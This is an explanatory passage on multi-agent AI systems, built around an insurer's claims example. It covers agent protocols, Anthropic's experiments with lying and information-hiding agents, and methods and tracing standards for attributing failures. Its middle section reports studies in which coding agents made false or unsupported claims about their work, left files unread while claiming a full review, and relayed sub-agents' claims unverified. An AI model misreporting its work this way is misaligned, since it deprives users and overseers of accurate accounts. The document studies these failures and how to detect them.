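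Kang and Diponegoro examine how far five protocols support such joint decisions. They check for six features: rules for admitting members, structured debate, voting, a record of minority views, referral to a person, and a tamper-evident log that can be used to reconstruct the decision. A protocol gets two points for each feature it fully supports and one for each it partly supports, for a maximum of 12. A2A scores 1 because its Agent Cards establish, in a limited way, who is taking part. MCP also scores 1, and none of the five scores more than 2.

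The low scores reflect the protocols' purpose. As Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge, A2A's designers wanted to help an orchestrator delegate a task, and an insurer that only needs an estimate can do without voting. They also seem too harsh in giving A2A nothing for referral to a person, because the AUTH_REQUIRED state lets an agent pause a task until a person approves it. The protocol doesn't specify when an agent must do this, so partial credit would be reasonable and would bring the score to 2.

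A2A lets developers add new message types and task states through extensions, which could supply most of the missing rules. By June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro had found no extension for this purpose. An existing extension adds identifiers that connect the logs of different systems, but it doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident. An insurer that has to justify a refusal to a regulator would have to build tamper-evident logs itself.

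### The case for opaque agents and its cost

A2A treats every agent as opaque. The orchestrator receives an agent's card, messages, task states and artifacts, but cannot access its model, memory or tools. According to a copy of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents can work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

Opacity protects the estimator's price data and instructions, which may be its most valuable assets. Its developer might refuse to connect it to an insurer that could copy them. Opacity also protects the estimator's other customers, whose claims may be in its memory.

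It also makes mixed systems practical. In Predoaia and colleagues' experiment, the agent that checked the syntax was a Java program without a language model, while others used Python and a language model. The orchestrator could treat them alike because it only had to send a request and read the answer. The estimator's developer can also replace its model without insurers having to change their software, although the new model may behave differently from the one they tested.

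The opacity of A2A agents has an advantage for testing. A2A's rules refer to visible behaviour, such as whether an agent rejects a message sent to a finished task, rather than to a sender's beliefs, as FIPA's did. A tester can therefore check conformance without access to the agent's internals.

The insurer can trace an error to the agent that made it, but no further. If the estimator returns €5,760 because it added tax twice, the insurer's trace shows the request, the states and the wrong figure, but not the step at which the error happened or whether a price list, a tool or the model was responsible. Task and context identifiers help the two companies match their logs, but the protocol doesn't require the estimator to keep a detailed log or share it.

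A contract can recover some of this. The insurer could require the estimator to store its traces and show them to an independent auditor who has agreed to keep them secret. It could also ask for an itemised artifact that lists the parts, labour and tax, so that it could check the arithmetic and notice if the tax appeared twice. But the list would still be the estimator's own account. An agent that guessed €4,800 and then divided it into plausible items could return the same list as one that had priced every item.

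## Anthropic's experiments with false and incomplete reports between agents

An orchestrator usually sees only its sub-agents' reports, not their work, so it has to decide how far to believe them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes what Claude models do when another agent's report is false, when only one agent knows the decisive fact, and when dozens of agents change the same program.

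### One lying scout among four

In the first experiment, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 scored decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. Its only information comes from four scouts, which are scripts, not language models. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision, and nobody warns the listener that a source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlap, so a false report eventually contradicts an honest one, which makes it possible to catch the liar.

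Anthropic compared the listener with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" excludes the liar's reports as soon as two other scouts have contradicted the liar. Suppose the hill road allows 60 km/h and the coast road 50. Two honest scouts report 60 for the hill road, and the liar reports 20. The average is about 47, so "trust everyone" selects the slower coast road. "Learn who lies" drops the 20 and selects the hill road. It also excludes the liar's reports from later decisions, which helps when only one honest scout has seen the same road as the liar and the listener would otherwise have no way to tell which of the two reports is true.

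As the lying agent gave false reports more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. If there were two routes, guessing would be right 50% of the time. Newer models generally did better, and this ordering held across four scenarios.

The experiment tests whether a model becomes suspicious without being told to. Anthropic concludes that its models know in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but aren't disposed to act on that knowledge. An orchestrator's developer can add a warning to its instructions, but Anthropic reports no run with one. Such a run would show whether the Sonnet models can't find the liar or don't look for one.

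The scripts also make the test artificial. The scouts couldn't answer questions, so the listener couldn't ask them for evidence as a real orchestrator might. A real faulty sub-agent is more likely to fail on a particular kind of task than at a constant rate.

### Facts that stay with one agent

The second experiment uses the "hidden profile", a design from social psychology. Four agents discuss two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then vote. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, but each agent also has facts of its own that should lead the group to the right one. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was correct nearly 100% of the time.

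The weaker groups did worse than a single coin toss because the shared facts lead every agent towards the same wrong answer. Even if each agent tossed its own coin and ties counted as failures, a majority would be right 31% of the time.

All of these models are Anthropic's, but other companies' models have the same weakness. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups with the facts split among their members averaged 30.1% accuracy, and single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

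In one task, four agents choose a place of refuge. West City has well-stocked hotels and lies across a bridge. East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks its walking trails. Each agent also knows something the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire has stopped the truck. North Hill is the right choice, but the agents must combine two agents' facts to rule out each alternative. On its own, "the river is below the bridge" sounds reassuring, so an agent may see no reason to mention it.

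Li and colleagues then changed how the agents communicated on 18 of the tasks:

| What the four agents did | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed freely | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussed while a "secretary" agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each gave one or two facts and a reason against the leading option, then voted | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Disclosed everything in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

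The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts, but they failed to share them. The secretary's results matter most for orchestrators, because much of their job is summarising reports. A good summary of what the sub-agents reported helped one model a lot and the other only a little, and it can't supply a fact that no sub-agent mentioned.

It's unclear whether better models will solve this. Anthropic says performance rises with a model's intelligence, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well a group of its copies would do. Anthropic's numbers look more like a jump by one model than a steady rise. Li and colleagues tested older models, so the jump may be recent.

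### A game built by up to 80 agents

In the third experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried three prompts. In one it told the agents to form teams, in another it specified the teams, and in the third it named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent.

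The choice of prompt made little difference, but the games were all so bad that their quality couldn't have revealed a modest benefit from having a leader. Anthropic also measured how the agents worked together, but averaged these results over the three prompts, so they don't show what the chief executive contributed. Giving an agent a title in its prompt is also a weak form of orchestration. The orchestrators in Magentic-One and AOrchestra decide which agent runs next and what to tell it, and the software enforces their decisions.

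The first measure was the share of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, that were merged into the main version. The second was code sharing, the extent to which an agent works on files that others also write. It is the average proportion of the agent's files written by other agents, with each file weighted by the proportion the agent wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. An agent that wrote 10% of each of two files scores 0.9.

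The models failed in different ways. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few of these reached the main version. Agents working on the same files often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a fair amount of shared code.

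A high acceptance rate can therefore mean either that agents coordinate well or that they avoid each other. Avoidance may be good enough for an orchestrator, which can assign agents separate files from the start. But avoidance fails when a change has to span several files, and Walden Yan of Cognition expected agents' unstated decisions to conflict in that case.

### Two estimates against one

The first two experiments seem to call for opposite remedies, because a listener that believes the liar should be more sceptical and a group that ignores the one agent with the decisive fact should be less so. Anthropic therefore argues that making agents more distrustful in general would fix the first failure but worsen the second.

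Suppose the insurer asks three sub-agents to estimate the loss from the burst pipe. All three have the first page of the plumber's quote, which gives a price of €4,000. Only the third also has the second page, which adds 20% tax. The orchestrator receives summaries with estimates of €4,000, €4,000 and €4,800. It would receive the same three figures if the price already included tax and the third sub-agent had added it again by mistake.

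| What the orchestrator does | Offer after the €500 deductible | If the lone report is right | If the lone report is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the three reports | €3,767 | €533 too little | €267 too much |
| Follows the majority | €3,500 | €800 too little | Correct |
| Reads the second page | €4,300 or €3,500 | Correct | Correct |

Averaging lets a mistaken report influence the result and keeps a correct one from deciding it. The majority rule protects the insurer from a single bad report but discards anything that only one sub-agent knows. The "learn who lies" rule could do lasting damage here, because the other two sub-agents contradict the third and the orchestrator would ignore it on later claims too. That rule suits scouts that report on the same road, but these three sub-agents have read different pages.

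No rule based on the three figures alone can be right in both cases, because the figures are the same in each. The orchestrator needs to know why the figures differ. It could require every sub-agent to return the sentence its figure relies on, and ordinary software could check that the sentence appears in the quote.

The two matching estimates are also weaker evidence than they seem, since both come from the same page. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that the case for majority voting assumes agents make independent errors. Agents with similar training and prompts can converge on the same wrong answer, and adding more of them doesn't help. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents built on the same model named their code branch "mvp-game-loop".

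Using models from different companies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three agents built on such models debate 1,754 questions. The agents split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these, about a quarter. The majority vote was correct on 74.3% of all questions. Picking the lone agent's answer whenever it was right would have raised this to 84.3%.

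So the majority is a sensible default when there is no way to check, but an orchestrator can't easily tell when to depart from it. When He and colleagues let another language model read the debates and overrule the vote, it did more harm than good. A small statistical classifier did better, using signs such as whether the lone agent held its position and brought new arguments. When it overturned a vote, it was right 81.2% of the time. The researchers tuned its threshold separately for each benchmark to get the largest gain, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new kinds of question.

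### Misleading reports without a planted liar

Real sub-agents are seldom told to lie, but their reports can still be false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them, most overstated success, for example by saying that a fix worked when the records didn't show that it did.

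Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 models from several companies to review sets of files in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). In 67.9% of the runs, the agents left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues made the material demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work.

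They also ran six of the models with and without mandatory sub-agents. Delegation increased the share of runs in which the team opened every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the team failed to disclose this in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Delegation may not have made the models less honest, since it also changed which reviews stayed incomplete. They judged only the final report, so the test can't show whether a sub-agent misled the orchestrator or the orchestrator left out a gap it had been told about.

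Internal reports and preliminary measurements suggest that Claude Opus 5 can relay sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them, according to a review in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Another Claude model, which had access to internal discussions, wrote the review. Anthropic called it broadly reasonable and said it planned to cover sub-agents in future assessments, but gave no figure for how often Opus 5 relays unverified claims.

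A contradiction from another sub-agent often doesn't stop an orchestrator from acting on a risky report either. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from four companies and found that orchestrators still acted on the report in 72% of such cases.

Summaries can hide such a contradiction before anyone considers it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests several ways a restriction can weaken as agents pass work to one another. Shortening a message can drop a field or turn an order to stop into a caveat, and repeated agreement can hide an objection behind an apparent consensus. In the insurer's case, a summary saying "the estimates are around €4,000" would not mention the tax.

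Yang and colleagues show that checking a report against the full record works much better than relying on the report. Their detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim with the messages and tool results that preceded it, so an orchestrator that keeps only the summaries can't run this check. The detector's F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93%, about 13 points higher than when the same model was just asked to find unfaithful claims.

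### An orchestrator that asks for missing facts

The agents in the hidden-profile and game experiments were peers, but Anthropic says that agents already work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs. The results may therefore overstate the difficulties of a system like the insurer's. The scout experiment is closer to an orchestrator's position because one agent decides based on several reports.

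Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, tested a controller that directs a hidden-profile discussion without answering the question itself. After each message, the controller measures how much the agents disagree, whether the message repeated known facts, and whether the group is becoming confident without new evidence. It then chooses an intervention, such as challenging the leading answer or requesting a fact nobody has shared. It sends challenges to the agent whose view differs most from the group's, and requests for facts to the agent that has spoken least.

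A controller with simple fixed thresholds raised average accuracy across 12 models to 83%, from 26% when the agents took turns. Agents that had all the facts from the start averaged 70%. Removing the step that draws out quiet agents lowered accuracy the most.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The controller's scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the scores it is compared with are multiples of 1/195, which would fit three runs of all 65 tasks. So Babu and colleagues seem to have tested the controller on fewer tasks, which may have been easier or harder than the rest. Counting messages also understates the computation the method needs, because the system tries out the alternatives and compares their effects before accepting an intervention.

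The insurer could use the easiest part of this without a controller. The orchestrator can ask each estimator which pages it has read, and whether anything in them would change the figure, before it settles on a loss of €4,000.

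## Who&When: finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

When the insurer's letter offers the wrong amount, someone has to find out where the error occurred in the run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that this is harder than in ordinary software because a conventional program usually stops with an error message at the point of failure, whereas an agent can make a bad decision and continue for many steps before the damage shows. Researchers have tried to classify these failures and, more ambitiously, to trace each one to the agent and step that caused it.

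### MAST: fourteen kinds of failure

Mert Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in 2025. It has 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | One of its modes | How it might look at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys the task specification | The estimator returns a price range although the orchestrator asked for one amount |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent fails to ask for clarification | The policy checker reads "03/04/2026" as 4 March without asking |
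| Task verification | An agent checks the result incompletely | A verifier approves the letter after checking only the customer's name |

To test whether people apply the modes consistently, three annotators labelled 15 traces independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

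A kappa of 0.88 means that two annotators agreed on 94% of their labels, if they would have agreed on half by chance. The developers also built a language-model judge to label traces in bulk, and the collection now has more than 1,600. The 0.88 measures how well people agreed on 15 of those traces, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the judge's labels.

MAST is based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, and it fits other systems less well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three of MAST's failure modes, including lost conversation history, don't arise when every agent keeps its own context. Other failures have no counterpart in MAST, such as when the rest of the team never discovers an agent's useful capability. That could easily happen with the insurer's outside estimator.

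One failure can fit several failure modes, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure. A label like "incomplete verification" helps a developer know what to look for, but not which of 40 steps to check.

### What makes an error decisive

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset to test whether a language model can find the agent and step responsible for a failure. The dataset contains 184 logs of failed attempts at questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. Magentic-One, the system with the two ledgers, produced the 58 logs in the "hand-crafted" subset. The 126 logs in the "algorithm-generated" subset come from teams of agents that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for each question.

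Zhang and colleagues define blame with a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Take a failed run and replace an agent's mistake at step t with a correct action. Leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones adjust. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake was a decisive error. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one, agent i's mistake at step t is decisive if

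Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one becomes the label.

Which step counts as the cause of a failure depends on how the later steps "adjust". Suppose the insurer's document reader harmlessly misspells the customer's street, and the estimator then omits the tax. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the spelling would also repair the estimate, so the misspelling would count as the cause because it came first.

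Under the stricter reading, in which later agents still make their own mistakes, a failed run may have no decisive error. If the estimator omits the tax and the letter writer forgets the deductible, correcting either mistake alone still leaves the letter wrong. *DeFA* (2026), a more recent attribution method, adds to the counterfactual the sensible condition that a correct alternative must have been feasible at that step.

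For Who&When, three experts settled such cases by judging which mistake in each log was the most serious. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30% of the labels, and the three discussed those labels until they agreed.

### Three ways to ask a language model

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for the decisive error in three ways. In the whole-log method, the model receives the entire log and outputs an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it receives one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the process on that half until one step remains.

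The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model didn't know the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| Step by step | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| Binary search | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |

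The whole-log method named the right agent about half the time, but all three methods found the right step in fewer than 17% of cases. On the algorithm-generated logs, which have at most ten steps, they were worse at finding the step than random choice. The step-by-step method's accuracy on those logs rose to 25.5% when it was given the correct answer to the task.

The paper's two best-known figures come from different methods. The whole-log method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, and the step-by-step method identified the right step 14.2% of the time. Both figures are averages over both subsets, with and without the correct answer provided.

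The step-by-step method has trouble with long logs because it can raise a false alarm at every step. If the model wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, it has only a 14% chance of reaching step 40. Binary search needs fewer judgements, but a single error makes it miss the step that caused the failure. A log of 128 steps takes seven judgements, and a model that gets each one right 80% of the time finds the step in only 21% of cases. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the step accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

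A developer may not need the exact step, though. On the hand-crafted logs, the whole-log method came within five steps of the labelled step in 43% of cases. Across all the Magentic-One failures, all three methods correctly identified WebSurfer, which operates the browser, as the agent most often responsible, and that is enough to decide which agent to improve first.

### From a log to a graph

A log lists steps in the order they happened, so dozens of unrelated steps can separate a mistake from its consequences. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHIEF, which uses a language model to turn the log into a graph. The model divides the run into subtasks, records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and draws an arrow wherever one step used another's output. The graph resembles the insurer's plan graph, but shows what the agents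 did rather than what the orchestrator planned.

CHIEF then describes what a correct result for each subtask would have looked like. It works backwards from the end of the run, comparing the actual results with these descriptions, and narrows the search from subtasks to agents to steps.

Next, CHIEF separates causes from symptoms. It treats a step as a cause if the step received correct information but produced a wrong result. When the agents get stuck in a loop, CHIEF attributes the failure to the orchestrator if the orchestrator keeps giving the same instruction despite the errors, and to the sub-agent if the orchestrator tries new approaches and the sub-agent still fails. It also discards any mistake that a later step corrected.

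On the hand-crafted logs, with the correct answers supplied, giving the model only the graph raised step accuracy from 5.2% to 19.0% but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%. CHIEF, which also uses the descriptions and the cause-finding rules, reached 29.3% for steps and 77.6% for agents.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, a method that finds the step where the failure becomes visible, usually the wrong final answer, and traces back all the information that went into it. EMFA then goes through those steps in order and notes where an error enters, spreads, changes form or gets corrected. It looks for loops separately, because agents can waste a run by repeating themselves without passing on any false information. This leaves at most four possible causes, and a model judges whether fixing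 each one would have prevented the failure. EMFA doesn't rerun anything to test these judgments.

### BLADE: checking how each agent used its information

An arrow from one step to another shows that the second used the first's output, but not whether it used it correctly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error went into the final answer. Arrows connect all of these steps, so they don't show which one introduced the error.

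BLADE audits such handoffs. For each step, it selects up to two earlier steps that the agent most likely relied on. A model then assigns one of nine labels to how the agent used that information. The labels include faithful use, misinterpretation, accepting a claim without checking it, passing on an existing error and repairing one. Finally, the model reads the full log and the audit's findings and identifies the decisive step, which can be one that the audit found no problem with.

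Guo and colleagues ran BLADE and seven other methods on the same model, Jev, so their results show what the method adds. Jev returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on Who&When, again when the methods are not given the tasks' correct answers.

| Method | Model | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step |
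|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log (2025) | GPT-4o | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Whole log (2026) | Jev | 50.0 | 24.1 | 64.3 | 50.0 |
| BLADE | Jev | 58.6 | 31.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |

Step accuracy has risen a great deal since 2025, and there seem to be two ways to raise it. EMFA used the old model with a more elaborate method. Jev did nearly as well with the simplest method, reading the whole log once. BLADE's audit added four percentage points to that on the algorithm-generated logs and seven on the hand-crafted ones.

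The hand-crafted subset has only 58 logs, too few to rank the new methods. EMFA beat CHIEF in step accuracy by two logs, and plain binary search using Jev tied with BLADE. Who&When's labels have also been public since 2025, so some of them may be in newer models' training data.

In Wang and colleagues' results, FAMAS has the highest step accuracy on the hand-crafted logs, at 41.4%. It reruns the task many times and compares the runs statistically to see which actions tend to go with failure. However, it had access to the correct answers and used almost eight times as many tokens as CHIEF.

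Guo and colleagues also used Who&When Pro, a newer dataset in which researchers planted the errors and so know where they are. BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of its failed Magentic-One runs, compared with 31.0% of the same system's natural failures. The whole-log method found the right step in 78.7% of the planted failures, so the difference comes mostly from the dataset. A planted error may stand out from the steps around it, and a natural failure often contains several mistakes. When BLADE's audit flagged a step as introducing an error, that step was the decisive one 59.5% of the time in the planted Magentic-One failures and 11.9% of the time on Who&When.

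Planted errors can also leave clues. Magentic-One's progress ledger keeps a copy of every instruction the orchestrator gives. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, only the planted step differed from its copy in the ledger, so a program could have found the error by comparing the two texts. Guo and colleagues removed the copies before testing.

### What the logs leave out

Some of the low scores may be due to Who&When's logs, which record what the agents wrote but not the instructions and context they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, reviewed all 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the log.

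Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single programming agent, but they treat its parts as separate components. The benchmark includes each agent's inputs, a description of how the developers set up the system, and the means to run it again. Given the correct answers, an agent that could search these traces named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system description, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Chen and colleagues report the difference in step accuracy as a 76% improvement, which is a relative increase equal to 13 percentage points.

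Rerunning the system from the suspected step, to test whether a correction would help, raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. In real investigations, the correct answer to the task is often unknown. Without it, the agent that searched the traces identified the responsible agent in 59.1% of cases and the step in 26.1%.

TraceElephant's scores aren't directly comparable with Who&When's because the two benchmarks attribute failures differently. Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues don't consider a run lost if a later agent has the job of catching the mistake, so when a verifier should have spotted a false claim and didn't, they blame the verifier.

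### When experts blame different steps

Suppose the insurer's customer gets a letter offering €3,500 instead of €4,300, and the trace shows the following.

| Step | What happened | The case for blaming it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The orchestrator asked the estimator for "the cost of the repair" | It didn't say whether to include tax |
| 2 | The estimator replied "€4,000" | It didn't ask, and didn't say that the figure excluded tax |
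| 3 | The orchestrator sent the figure to the letter writer | It didn't check what the figure included |
| 4 | The letter writer subtracted €500 and offered €3,500 | None, if it could rely on the figure |

Correcting any of the first three steps would have produced the right letter. Under Who&When's rule, the decisive failure is the ambiguous instruction, because it came first. Under TraceElephant's rule, it is the unchecked reply at step 3, if checking replies was part of the orchestrator's job. An experienced claims handler might blame the estimator, reasoning that anyone who prices repairs for a living should know to ask about tax.

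*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of ambiguity is normal because what counts as a mistake depends on how the observer thinks the agents should have done the job. In its example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and faults them for starting with a program, while another accepts the program and blames a different step.

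The MP-Bench benchmark has 289 logs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Three experts separately marked every step in each log that they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by one.

These figures make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is, because they count a step only once even if all three experts marked it. When each expert's marks are counted separately, about 35% were on steps that no other expert marked, and roughly 30% were on steps that all three marked. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, so part of the disagreement may be about minor mistakes. TraceElephant's annotators, who each had to choose one component and one step, agreed rather more. Their first-round agreement, corrected for chance as kappa is, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for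 the step. Together with MAST's 0.88, this suggests that people agree more easily on what kind of failure occurred than on where it began.

MP-Bench keeps the disagreement and ranks the steps by the share of experts who marked them. Suppose one expert marks steps 1 and 3 of the insurer's trace, another marks steps 2 and 3, and the last marks only step 3. Step 3 then has a share of 1, and steps 1 and 2 have a share of 1/3 each. A method also has to rank the steps, and its score is

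score = D(method's ranking) / D(experts' ranking)

where D adds up the shares, each divided by log₂(position + 1), so that the top positions count most. A method that ranks the steps 1, 3, 2 gets 1.13 / 1.38, or 0.82, because it found all three but put a less agreed one at the top. Who&When would give this method full marks for naming step 1, and nothing to a method that put step 3 first, even though all three experts consider step 3 a mistake.

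By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on the hand-crafted logs, compared with 0.24 for a random ranking, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.81 on the automatically generated ones, compared with 0.42. In and colleagues conclude that language models are reasonably good at attributing failures, and that the near-random results of 2025 came from assuming that each failure has a single cause.

They are right that a single label can misrepresent a failure, but this probably explains only part of the earlier results. They used newer models than the 2025 tests, different labels and a measure that gives partial credit, and any of these could explain the improvement. Jev found the labelled step in half of Who&When's algorithm-generated logs, which suggests that a newer model can do much better even when only one answer is accepted.

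In and colleagues also ran each model three times and found that the same model often blamed different steps, much as the experts did. They interpret this as the model taking several perspectives, but it could just as well be guessing. Combining one run from each of several models is more promising, since most of these mixtures scored higher than three runs of any single model. On a stricter version of the measure, the best mixture raised the score on the hand-crafted logs from 0.44 to 0.50.

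The insurer owns its system, so it can test each possible cause of the failure. It could rerun the claim several times with each of three repairs: a clearer instruction, an estimator that asks about tax, and an orchestrator that checks the reply. If all three produce the right letter, the choice between them depends on what other errors each would prevent. Adding "including tax" to the instruction removes only this ambiguity, while checking what the estimator's figure includes would also catch an estimate that added the tax twice.

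## OpenTelemetry traces and the truth of an orchestrator's stated reasons

Methods for finding the cause of a failed run work better when the record includes what each agent received. An insurer that uses agents from several makers can assemble such a record only if all the agents write logs in a compatible format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for monitoring ordinary software and is now extending it to AI agents. A trace in this format can show which agents ran and when, but finding out why the orchestrator chose them is harder, because usually the only account of its reasons is one the model wrote itself.

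### Spans, parents and attributes

An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation with its name, start and end times, and a list of details called attributes. Every span has its own identifier and the identifier of the trace. Every span except the first also has the identifier of its parent, the operation it belongs to. Monitoring software uses these identifiers to draw the run as a tree. A span can also link to spans other than its parent, for example to show that one step used another's output.

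OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out common names for what agents do. The main operations are these:

| Operation | What the span records |
|---|---|
| invoke_workflow | A run of a whole workflow |
| create_agent | The creation of an agent, usually on a remote service |
| invoke_agent | A call to an agent |
| plan | The division of a task into steps |
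| chat | A call to a language model |
| execute_tool | The use of a tool |

A span for a call to an agent must name the operation and the model's provider. It must also include the agent's name and version if they are available, and the type of error if the call failed. OpenTelemetry only recommends including token counts and settings such as the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies.

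A trace includes the agent's instructions and the messages it received and returned only if the developer chooses to record them. With the default settings, the insurer's trace would show that the estimator ran for 50 seconds but not what price it worked from. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. Recording them would put customers' addresses and claim details into the monitoring system, so the insurer would have to decide who may read them and how long to keep them. The conventions allow software to filter or shorten messages before storing them.

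Many operators also save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. A sample is enough to measure average speed, but an insurer that may have to explain any single claim needs to keep every trace.

The conventions are still a draft. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Names can still change, so two agents that follow different versions may record the same fact under different labels. Developers also have to add the code that produces spans, or use a toolkit that includes it.

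The "plan" operation comes closest to recording an orchestrator's decisions. Krishnachaitanyakc (2026) proposed it in April in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, arguing that planning takes time and can fail separately from the work that follows. The proposal added no new attributes, so a plan span has no dedicated field for the reason behind a choice.

### A trace of the burst pipe claim

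Suppose the insurer keeps its own estimator for simple losses and uses the outside firm's estimator for the rest. The orchestrator decides which of them gets each claim. A shortened trace of the burst pipe claim could look like this:

| Span | Parent | Operation | Start | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | invoke_agent: orchestrator | 10:00:00 | 83 s |
| 2 | 1 | invoke_agent: document reader | 10:00:01 | 20 s |
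| 3 | 2 | execute_tool: read_pdf | 10:00:02 | 3 s |
| 4 | 1 | plan: choose the next agents | 10:00:21 | 2 s |
| 5 | 1 | invoke_agent: policy checker | 10:00:23 | 30 s |
| 6 | 1 | invoke_agent: outside estimator | 10:00:23 | 50 s |
| 7 | 1 | invoke_agent: letter writer | 10:01:13 | 10 s |

How much the insurer can learn from it depends on whether it also stored the messages.

| Question | Default trace | Trace with messages |
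|---|---|---|
| Which estimator did the orchestrator call? | The outside one | The outside one |
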